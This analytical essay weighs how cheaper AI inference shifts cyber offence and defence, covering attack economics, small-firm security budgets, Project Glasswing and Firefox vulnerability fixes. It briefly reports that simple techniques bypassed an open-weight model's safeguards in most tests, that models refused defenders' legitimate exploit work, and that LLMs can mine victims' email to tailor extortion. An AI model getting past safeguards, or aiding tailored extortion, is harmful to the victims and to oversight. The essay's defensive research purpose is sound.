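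When attempts get cheaper, the attacker can tolerate more failures, so the diagnosis can be less accurate. If c + h falls from $5,200 to $250, as in the first half of the table, one success in about 400 is enough, and the sign needs to be only 24 times as common among viable firms as among other firms, which is close to the ratio for a mammogram. If h is $5,000, the required ratio falls only from 500 to about 250. AI can also improve the diagnosis by reading a firm's public records and checking which software it runs.

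Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, as with spam. An AI agent that works on each firm separately isn't scalable in this sense, even at $50 an attempt. Attacking twice as many firms costs twice as much, and a million attempts would cost $50 million, so the attacker still has to be selective. In the earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that attackers who put effort into each victim need people whose wealth is both visible and far above average. At $50 an attempt, victims of about average wealth can be worth attacking, and these include small firms.

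### Organisations that trail in security

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, apply this reasoning to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, understaff their security and install patches late. Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations have made a defensible bet that attackers probably won't bother with them, so security spending would be wasted.

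Murphy and Stone argue that the bet worked because attacks needed skilled people at nearly every step and such people were scarce. Software companies pay well for the same skills, and police sometimes catch the criminals who remain. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken each of these protections. One person will be able to supervise many attacks, people with little training will be able to attempt them, and investigators will no longer be able to recognise culprits by their habits and reused tools. The first two changes lower the cost of labour, and the third lowers the risk of arrest, a part of h that inference prices don't directly affect.

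Murphy and Stone have better evidence for the labour saving than for the change in arrests. They cite tests in which models, given a short description of a known flaw, broke into some systems unaided, and AI agents have improved a great deal since. Their claim about investigators is a forecast. Criminals who use AI still have to move the money, and Murphy and Stone don't show that this leaves fewer traces than it used to.

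Organisations of any size can fall behind on security. In March 2017, staff at Equifax, a large American credit-reporting company, patched a known flaw but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application two months later, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete list of the company's systems.

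The Equifax case fits only part of their argument. Equifax was a lucrative and obvious target, so the attack rule would never have protected it. Its problem was that it was a large organisation that couldn't carry out its own plans. A ten-person firm with a few laptops and rented software has much less to keep track of, but it may have nobody assigned to do it.

### More money from each victim

If AI raises V, more firms become worth attacking even where c is already close to zero. The 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack suggests that V could rise a lot. Murphy and Stone put the economic damage at more than $4 billion and the ransoms at about $250,000, so the attackers collected roughly $1 for every $16,000 of harm.

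Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that language models can make a hacked computer worth more to the attacker. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim alike, because studying each one would take too much human time. A model can read everything on a victim's machine and work out what that victim would pay most to keep private or get back.

Researchers tested automated email reading on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its hits were right. A standard search tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% right. The model also found evidence of an executive's affair without human help. The standard tool cost $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. At that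 rate, reading all the email in a ten-person firm would cost about $4 to $7.

The experiment shows that a model can find sensitive material, but not that victims would pay. Each tailored threat also needs its own negotiation, which adds to h unless a model handles that too.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a second way in which attackers might reach small firms: through little-used software. They write the value of an attack as

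profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so attackers concentrate on the popular one. If an attacker earns $1 per user, an invented figure, then a $50,000 exploit for the small program loses $40,000. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $500, the attacker makes $9,500. Small programs like the dentists' booking program also get little of the free scanning that curl's maintainers found so tiring.

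Models' mistakes matter less to attackers than to most businesses. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a model wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of cases, the attacker loses about 10% of the profit. Their argument, written in May 2025, focused on easy flaws because models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws. Models have since found many hard ones, so popular software is now at risk too, and the argument about obscure software has become stronger.

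### What firms of different sizes do

Murphy and Stone based their picture of weak security partly on a British government survey, in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password). The newest edition is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Of the 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025, 34% had a two-week update policy and 47% used two-factor login.

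The share of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten staff) using two-factor login rose from 35% to 43% in a year, compared with 90% of large businesses. Only 34% of businesses overall have a policy of installing software updates within two weeks, compared with 56% of medium-sized businesses and 73% of large ones, which implies that the smallest firms do much worse. The table lists other practices.

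| | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Has a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Reviews immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Uses an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Has a separate cyber insurance policy | 8% | 15% | 24% | 32% |

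The share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%.

Part of the difficulty is that the person responsible for security in a small firm is often not an IT specialist. When DSIT asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security, only 3% of those it reached in micro businesses had a specific IT role. In small businesses, 26% were general office managers. A firm like that can buy a security tool, but someone still has to understand its warnings while doing other work.

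### How much a small firm should spend

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what is still the best-known answer to how much a firm should spend on security. In their model, a firm's expected yearly loss is the chance of a breach that year multiplied by what the breach would cost. Spending on security lowers that chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. For the two broad families of curves they used to relate spending to the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, about 37%, of the expected loss before this spending.

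A simple curve shows where the 37% comes from. Let spending z reduce the chance of a breach to v × e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The firm wants the smallest total of

z + vL × e^(−kz).

It should spend until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens at

z = ln(kvL) / k.

Dividing the optimal spending by the expected loss, vL, gives ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. This share peaks at 1/e, when x equals e. If x is less than 1, the firm does best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves less than a dollar.

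To apply this to a small firm, we need the yearly chance of a breach (v) and the loss it would cause (L). For v, the UK survey found that 3% of businesses had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing (fraudulent emails) in the past year. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined about 70,000 American cyber insurance claims, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business study finds median breach costs have nearly doubled since 2019* gives the median cost in 2024 as $110,000, which we use for L. The expected loss is then $3,300 a year, and Gordon and Loeb would have the firm spend at most about $1,200.

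The table adds two invented assumptions: each $1,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, and cheaper AI attacks quadruple that chance. The last column also assumes that AI cuts protection to a quarter of its cost.

| | Before | Attacks get cheaper | Protection gets cheaper too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach with no spending | 3% | 12% | 12% |
| Cost of halving the chance | $1,000 | $1,000 | $250 |
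| Best yearly spending | $1,190 | $3,190 | $1,300 |
| Chance of a breach after spending | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Spending plus expected loss | $2,640 | $4,640 | $1,660 |

If only attacks get cheaper, the firm spends $2,000 more a year to return to its earlier level of risk. If protection gets cheaper by the same factor, the firm spends about as much as before and ends up safer. It gains in that case only if it buys the cheaper protection and the cost of its own staff time doesn't cancel the saving.

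These estimates depend heavily on L. Insurance claims overstate the typical loss, because firms claim only for serious incidents. British businesses report a median cost of £250 for cyber crimes other than phishing, and only about a tenth report a cost of £5,000 or more. Even if every such crime cost £5,000, the expected loss would be £150 a year and the spending limit £55. DSIT warns that its survey misses some of the rare, very expensive cases, so the true expected loss is probably between the survey and insurance estimates. Even so, spending almost nothing on security may well be a sound financial decision for a small firm.

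Some of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions fit small firms badly. Firms often can't buy security in small increments. A service that costs $2,000 a year and removes 80% of a $3,300 expected loss saves $2,640, so it is worth buying even though it costs 61% of that loss. The model also counts only the firm's own losses, not those of its customers.

The model also assumes that the owner cares only about averages. In the worst 2.5% of cases, a breach cost small and medium-sized businesses more than 7% of their revenue, according to Verizon's *Cybersecurity insights for SMBs* (2026). For larger companies, the equivalent figure was no more than 2%, HIPAA Journal reports. An owner who could lose the business has good reason to spend more than the model's result, or to buy insurance.

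The most serious omission is the attacker's calculation. A criminal who expects to take $30,000 from a firm will leave it alone as long as p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below (c + h)/V. With c at $5,000 and h at $200, the firm is safe if fewer than 17% of attempts would succeed. With c at $50, the limit drops to 0.8%, so the firm has to become about 20 times harder to break into to deter the attacker. Spending that falls short of the limit still lowers the risk, but it no longer makes the firm unprofitable to attack.

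### Providers, insurers and AI services

A small firm can leave some of this work to its suppliers. If it rents its email, accounts and booking system from large providers, they install the patches, usually faster than the firm would. Murphy and Stone accept that trailing organisations benefit when their suppliers improve. In DSIT's interviews, organisations with few staff valued external providers for their ability to respond outside office hours.

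However, outside companies were involved in 55% of the breaches Verizon studied at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 48% of all breaches. This shows that handing over the work doesn't remove every risk, but not that renting is more dangerous, because firms that rent nearly everything will have a supplier involved in most of their breaches. Among the suppliers Verizon studied whose cloud accounts lacked proper two-factor login, only 23% had fully fixed the problem. A small firm can't check this, and only 22% of small businesses try to review their suppliers at all.

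Insurers can demand minimum security standards that a small firm would not otherwise have chosen. The usual British standard is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that insurance would be "prohibitively expensive" without it. The share of small businesses with the certificate rose from 5% to 12% in a year.

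That is fast growth from a low base, and only 5% of all businesses hold it. About 47% have some cyber cover, but mostly as part of a wider policy, and 22% don't know whether they have any. Among those without cover, 39% weren't aware that cyber insurance existed, so insurers can't raise those firms' security standards.

The third possibility is that cheap AI services do the work of the security staff that small firms never had. Murphy and Stone doubt that falling prices will be enough, because each organisation has its own mix of systems and adapting a new tool to them is slow and expensive. That is a good objection for a company like Equifax, but it is weaker for a dental practice whose systems are much the same as those of thousands of others, since a provider can adapt the tool once and sell it to all of them.

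Price matters a good deal for a firm this size. The round-the-clock AI monitor in the earlier example costs $17,520 a year, nearly 15 times the $1,190 the firm should spend before attacks get cheaper. After a tenfold fall in price, the monitor would cost $1,752, which is still more than $1,190 but well within the $3,190 the firm should spend afterwards.

By late 2025, about 21% of British businesses had adopted any AI tools, and most of those interviewed didn't use AI for defence. Some were open to it. "If somebody brought out an AI security product, then I'd look at it," someone at one small business told the interviewers. The business would first want the equivalent of an accountant's qualification, while attackers can use a model without waiting for certification.

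### Who gets hit

Small and medium-sized businesses made up 96% of the known ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 data, according to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*. Because well over 99% of businesses are small or medium-sized, a large company was at least four times as likely as a smaller one to appear among the victims, so the 96% figure doesn't show that criminals prefer smaller businesses.

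In Britain, ransomware also hit larger firms more often, affecting 7% of large businesses, 3% of medium-sized ones and 1% of businesses overall. DSIT warns that small firms may miss some attacks, which would make their overall cyber crime figures too low. Ransomware is hard to miss because it comes with a demand for money, so this difference is probably real. However, it rests on few cases because only 155 large businesses took part.

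Email fraud is also more common at bigger firms. In the UK survey, 47% of large businesses and 38% of medium-sized ones had been impersonated, or had staff impersonated, compared with 12% overall. About 3% of all businesses lost money or goods, or otherwise suffered fraud, after a cyber breach. The median cost was £110, though a tenth of cases cost £12,000 or more. In American healthcare, HIPAA Journal reports, email fraud made up 22% of insurance claims but only 10% of the costs. Ransomware made up 39% of claims and 60% of the costs, with a median of $77,051, which would be a heavy loss for a dental practice.

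Attackers who get into a smaller firm are more likely to go on to encrypt its data or extort money. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before either happened, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000. In the attack rule, smaller firms therefore have a higher p, while larger firms have a higher V. The smallest firms surveyed would count as medium-sized or large in Britain, so the survey is weak evidence about shops and surgeries.

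Attackers may not weigh individual firms as carefully as the rule implies. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon's finding that many attacks on small firms are opportunistic. They depend less on the victim's industry or revenue than on whether its passwords had leaked or its equipment was unpatched. This is still consistent with attackers needing to make a profit, because finding such a weakness costs little and raises p so much that a modest V is enough.

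Ransom payments roughly indicate what such an attack earns. In Verizon's data, 69% of victims didn't pay, and the median payment was $139,875. That works out to about $43,000 per victim, or $4,300 per attempt if one in ten succeeds. An attacker who spends $5,000 on inference and $200 on everything else would lose money on such a firm. If inference cost $50 instead, the attacker would make about $4,000. If the non-inference cost, h, were $5,000, the attack would lose money even with free inference. The average payment is probably higher than the median, since a few victims pay enormous sums, but both costs seem to matter for attacks on the typical victim.

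If cheaper inference were already leading attackers to target poorer victims, typical ransoms should shrink and more small firms should report attacks. Typical ransoms have shrunk. Verizon reported that the median payment fell from $150,000 the year before, and Sophos found that the median demand had dropped by 65% in two years. Victims' refusal to pay could also explain the decline, and victims recovered their encrypted data from backups in two-thirds of cases, up 12 percentage points on 2025.

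Murphy and Stone's surge was not visible in the survey by the end of 2025. Ransomware attacks on British micro businesses fell from 3% to 1% over two years, and the share of all businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing stayed at 3 or 4%. Criminals were already using AI by then, but mostly for familiar work. Verizon found that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malicious software it observed used uncommon techniques. These figures predate the 2026 models that could take over a test network for about $50 of inference, so they reflect a higher c.

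## Advantages that only defenders can buy

A company that makes software for thousands of small firms can do some things that attackers can't. It can search a program for flaws before anyone outside has seen it, and it can change how the program is built. It may also get a new AI model months before criminals have anything as good, or share the cost of a search with everyone else who uses the same code.

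*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one from earlier writing. The defensive arguments include that defenders decide how their systems are built, can watch their own networks and outnumber attackers. The offensive arguments include that attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders have to keep everything running and need more people's approval to act. The list also includes both the argument that attackers need only one success and the counterargument that they must get through every layer of defence.

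Lohn, who works at Georgetown University, expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and concludes that no single answer covers them all. He calls his assessments preliminary. The data are also poor. In his earlier work, estimates of the cost of an offensive operation varied by six orders of magnitude. He finds it more useful to ask what would push the balance towards defence. Cheaper inference won't make attackers' activities legitimate, but it could help defenders make more of their control over how systems are built.

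### Searching before release

A software maker can search a program for vulnerabilities before releasing it, when attackers usually have nothing to search. Open-source projects such as Firefox give up part of this advantage because anyone can read their code during development.

After release, attackers normally have only the compiled program. Compiling removes most of the names and comments that explained the source code, so attackers have to reverse engineer the program by working out what its machine instructions do. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, list reverse engineering among the fixed costs of developing an exploit.

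The formula for exposed flaws gives an idea of what secret source code is worth. Suppose searching the finished program costs m times as much as searching the source. If both sides spend the same amount, the number of exposed flaws falls from k to

k × log₂(1 + 1/m).

With m at 10, that is 0.14k. If AI improves at reverse engineering and m falls to 2, it rises to 0.58k, and the defender loses much of the benefit. These values of m are invented, but models that can search code can probably also help reconstruct it, so cheaper inference is likely to reduce this advantage.

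Reconstructing what a program was supposed to do is harder. A dental practice may decide that receptionists can see appointments but not X-rays. If the booking program shows them X-rays anyway, its code may still look correct. A defender's model with the design documents can check the program against the rule, while an attacker's model has to guess the rule.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* gives some evidence that inside knowledge matters even when the code is public. Mozilla found that other projects might be able to reuse the software that runs its agents, but not the whole process around it. Choosing where to look, recognising known bugs and releasing fixes all depended on details of Firefox and took many rounds of adjustment with its engineers. Mozilla didn't run the same search without that knowledge, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

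Owners of online services keep more of the advantage because the program never leaves their servers. Attackers can only send it requests and study the replies, and the owner can record every request.

Faster programming could cancel the gain from searching early. Suppose a company's checks catch half of all flaws before release. If AI helps it write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the checks must catch five-sixths of the flaws to keep the number released from rising. Cheap inference can make better checks affordable, especially as scanning a small change costs much less than scanning a whole program. Mozilla planned to have models scan every change added to Firefox, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning file by file. The company still has to wait for the results and act on them, which is hard to insist on while competitors are releasing software.

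### Removing a whole class of flaw

A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for a piece of data, or keeps using space it has already released. Older languages such as C allow these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them, either by refusing to compile the faulty code or by stopping the program before it does harm.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found. About 70% of the 95 entries it listed from the CVE register in November were memory errors, which Rust is designed to prevent. Memory errors probably make up a smaller share of all flaws, since they often cause a crash and are therefore easy to confirm. The other entries included a way to bypass the login of Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, and a way to forge certificates accepted by wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, neither of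 which Rust would have prevented. One of the memory errors was in a Rust file in the network monitor Suricata. This can happen because Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks where they need to.

Google showed that a project can benefit from memory-safe languages without rewriting all its code. Its Android team wrote much of its new code in these languages and left most of the old code alone. By Google's count, memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. The approach relies on old code getting safer as people find and fix its flaws. The age of code is less reassuring now that models are finding bugs everyone had missed, such as the 15-year-old and 20-year-old ones on Mozilla's list.

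Proof can give a stronger guarantee than a safer language. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). In 2009 its developers reported a proof that its 8,700 lines of C did what a precise written specification required. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, or roughly 23 lines of proof and half a working day for each line of code. At that rate, proving a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

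AI is well suited to writing proofs because a computer can check every step, so an agent can keep trying until a proof passes. Even if AI did nine-tenths of the work, verifying the million-line program at the seL4 rate would still take about 230 person-years, so the share that people have to do matters more than the price of tokens. People would mostly be deciding what the specification should say, and cheap inference helps less with that.

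A proof also covers only the properties in its specification, and it holds only if its assumptions are true. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written low-level code were correct, and it didn't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes. If the specification for the booking program leaves out who may open a patient's file, a program that doesn't check this can still be proved correct.

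A design change can sometimes remove a class of flaw at much lower cost. Firefox displays web pages inside a sandbox, a confined process with few powers over the rest of the computer. Outside researchers had found several ways to escape it that relied on the same feature of the browser's own code. Mozilla locked that feature instead of repairing the flaws one by one. It later found in the logs of its AI agents that they had tried this route many times and failed. The change sets r to zero for the whole class in the exposure formula, so an attacker gains nothing from searching more for flaws of that kind.

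But the barriers can have flaws too. The models also found a gap in another part of Firefox's sandboxing, which confines code that Mozilla gets from other projects.

Old systems limit all these methods. Servers that run unsupported versions of PHP won't benefit from a safer version unless someone installs it, and a factory controller or a discontinued firewall may have no one left to rewrite its software. Cheaper inference lowers the price of a rewrite, but somebody still has to own the code, want the change and test it with every customer's equipment.

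### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start by letting them use Claude Mythos Preview before it was generally available. The project started with about 50 organisations, which used the model to look for flaws in their own important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after the first month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

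Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May the model had listed 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers agreed with that rating for 62.4% of the 1,752 they checked. If that rate holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

Few of these flaws had been repaired. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and knew of patches for 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. It reports that these flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws. The typical wait was certain to be longer, because 86% were still open.

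The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and found it suspicious that the data showed so many flaws and almost no patches. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic says that people who find a flaw normally keep it secret for 90 days so that users can be protected first. That is a good reason to wait, but outsiders must rely on the company's own count in the meantime.

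### Firefox

The Firefox team had the staff and the authority to fix the flaws it found. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal browsing could trigger the flaw, but an attacker usually needs several such flaws to take over a computer through Firefox.

Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The 271 made up most of them. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally between bugs that Mythos found and Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs found by other AI models, and bugs found by older methods such as fuzzing. Older methods therefore still produced around 37 fixes, slightly more than a normal month's total in 2025. The AI searches added to what the older methods were finding, as expected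 from a new discovery curve.

The team had started with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and improved the software around it before getting Mythos Preview, so the new model wasn't the only cause of the increase. Mozilla also needed many people. More than 100 contributed code, while others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla doesn't say how much the inference cost.

The supply of flaws to fix didn't run out. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, fixed 167, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. Of these, 108 (65%) were rated high, almost the same share as in April's 271. The totals are harder to compare because, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), Firefox now has a faster release cycle and publishes internally found memory flaws separately instead of in groups. A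 lower count per release doesn't necessarily mean fewer fixes per month.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber identified another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). An attacker with a different model might therefore have found flaws that months of heavy searching with one company's models had missed.

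### How long the head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have a comparable model. Zhuo and colleagues argue that restrictions on access stop working once such a model is available to download, because its developer can't add safeguards afterwards.

In October 2026 Epoch AI compared models on an index of cybersecurity ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for older open-weight models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These gaps are averages over many tests, so attackers could catch up sooner on a particular skill.

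Glasswing's lead may have been shorter than Epoch AI's estimate. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Glasswing began. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a rival model, so it has an interest in how GLM-5.3 compares, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and test it.

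### What maintainers can repair in six months

The dashboard's figures allow an estimate of how many flaws maintainers can patch during such a lead. On 22 May it listed 1,596 flaws reported to open-source maintainers and 97 patched, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched. Maintainers had therefore patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about 99 a month.

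The table compares that rate with the 5,087 flaws reported by November.

| Length of the head start | Flaws patched at 99 a month | Share of the 5,087 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Glasswing's launch to GLM-5.3) | 396 | 8% |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's lower estimate) | 594 | 12% |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's upper estimate) | 693 | 14% |

Maintainers would have to work more than seven times as fast to repair all of them in seven months. Anthropic was adding about 650 reports a month, more than six reports for every patch. Its models had listed 37,966 possible flaws, and outside firms had not reviewed most of them.

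Maintainers have probably removed a larger share of the danger than of the flaws. In May, they had patched 14% of the high and critical flaws but only 6% of all those reported, so they seem to have dealt with the worst first. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the project releases a fix, even if few users have installed it.

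The security company VulnCheck was much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and only 15 between early September and early November. These figures come from Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list that reveals details of each flaw in stages. But VulnCheck also traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, so 217 is a poor measure of how many flaws have been repaired.

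VulnCheck also treats the sharp rise in duplicates, to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws during the wait. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that a duplicate in the ledger is a flaw Anthropic's own models had listed twice. The number therefore reflects untidy record-keeping and doesn't measure rediscovery by attackers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures, likewise accepts only part of the criticism. It adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

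VulnCheck is right that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. It also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws. That is good news for defenders, though the low number may have more to do with which flaws attackers want than with the value of the programme.

In April, Mozilla shipped more than four times as many security fixes as the 680 projects combined shipped in an average month for flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic reports that companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It thinks they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies and the open-source projects may have been fixing quite different kinds of flaw, so the difference in speed is only a rough guide to how much owning the code helps.

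Cheaper inference does little to lengthen defenders' head start, and more scanning during that time mostly adds to the backlog of findings. But defenders get a new head start with each stronger model. If open-weight models stay six months behind, a defender that can clear each new batch of findings within six months stays ahead of anyone limited to those models. Mozilla may be able to do that, but most volunteer projects clearly can't.

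### Defenders without access

If 200 organisations get early access to a model, nearly everyone else is left out, including most of the maintainers whose code those organisations use. A maintainer outside the programme may receive a vulnerability report from someone with a better model but be unable to use that model to check the proposed fix.

One solution is to share the results of a search without sharing the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began running the scans in Claude Security on its newer Mythos 5 model, SecurityWeek reports. The service is for businesses, which receive findings and suggested fixes for their own code but can't use the model for anything else. The scanning service that sent curl its 45 findings works similarly for open-source projects. Such services reach many more defenders, but they leave more human checking to whoever receives the findings.

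Safeguards cause another problem, because a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous asks a model for much the same thing as a criminal does. Some models refused most or all of the attack puzzles in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. Anthropic addresses this with a verification programme that lifts certain restrictions for security professionals. A company with a security department can apply fairly easily, but it may be harder for an anonymous volunteer or a general office manager.

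Zhuo and colleagues think defenders need agents trained to attack, because a tool that only flags suspicious code doesn't predict what an attacker will be able to do with that code. They would confine these agents to closely monitored test networks and use the findings to train purely defensive agents. Criminals with an open-weight model don't need anyone's permission, so every delay in approving an honest user shortens the defenders' head start.

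### Paying for shared code

Users can search shared software cheaply by pooling their money, but each would rather someone else paid, which economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose a $100,000 search of the booking program would prevent $1 million of losses, spread evenly over 5,000 dental practices. If every practice pays $20, each avoids $200 of losses. But if only one pays, its $20 buys 1/5,000 of the search, preventing $200 of losses across the whole group and about 4 cents of its own. Each practice therefore does better to keep its $20 and hope the others contribute.

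Cheaper inference makes it more likely that one large user will pay for a search that benefits everybody. If the search costs $100,000, buying it alone is worthwhile only for a company that would bear at least 10% of the losses. If the price falls to $10,000, it is worthwhile for a company that would bear 1%, and there are many more of those. The other users still benefit without paying.

Large AI companies are already paying for some of this. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million in credits for its models, after an earlier $4 million. The fund will support repairs to flaws in widely used projects, automated scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026).

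Credits pay for inference, but maintainers need programmers' time more. At $152 per task, the cost of systems in DARPA's contest, using AI to try to repair all 5,087 reported flaws would cost about $770,000, a small part of the fund. If a programmer then spent one day on each flaw at $100 an hour, the labour would cost about $4 million, which credits can't cover. One day is a guess, and the more serious flaws would take longer.

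Much of that labour is currently free. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching of JavaScript software. Gascón works on security for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects. The foundation's security team stopped work from 17 September to 6 October to give the volunteers a rest. No emergency came up, and the team still published 34 CVE entries in September, its highest monthly total so far. Companies that rely on this code save money by not paying for the work, but they depend on the volunteers' willingness to continue.

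### Attackers first, defenders later

In *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, published in October, Schneier (2025) quoted and agreed with a forecast by Miessler, another security writer. Miessler expected attackers to have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against less advanced defenders. He expected defenders to pull ahead after that because their AI could use inside knowledge of the company. Attackers' models can already use whatever is public about a target, but he thought defenders would have to wait because models were nowhere near ready to handle the context of an entire company.

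Anthropic also expects a dangerous period when people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, then one when important code is much safer and hacking is far less common, but it gives no dates. The order is the same in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where attackers gain until defenders have found most of the flaws. The model doesn't support Miessler's reason, though, because neither side in it has inside knowledge.

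The evidence from 2026 fits Miessler's distinction between strong and weak defenders better than it fits a single date for everyone. Within seven months of Schneier's post, Mozilla was repairing huge numbers of flaws, while volunteer maintainers were falling further behind. Attackers used more published flaws than in 2025, according to Google's records, as the forecast would predict. But the British surveys had found no surge in break-ins by the end of 2025.

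Miessler predicts that the advantage will shift from attackers to defenders between late 2028 and late 2030. If well-defended companies' losses don't rise relative to their online business before then, attackers will have had no real period of advantage over them. If these relative losses are still rising after 2030, even with AI that can read all the companies' internal records, the prediction that defenders will gain the advantage will have failed. The number of flaws found can't test either prediction, because better tools increase it whichever side has the advantage.

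Researchers could test Miessler's reasoning sooner. They could run the same model with the same token budget on a set of companies' systems, once with internal documents and once with only what an outsider can see. If the documents barely help the model find or fix vulnerabilities, inside knowledge can't put defenders ahead. Defenders might still win through safer programming languages and better designs, but a company that had spent years feeding its records to an AI system would have worked on the wrong advantage.
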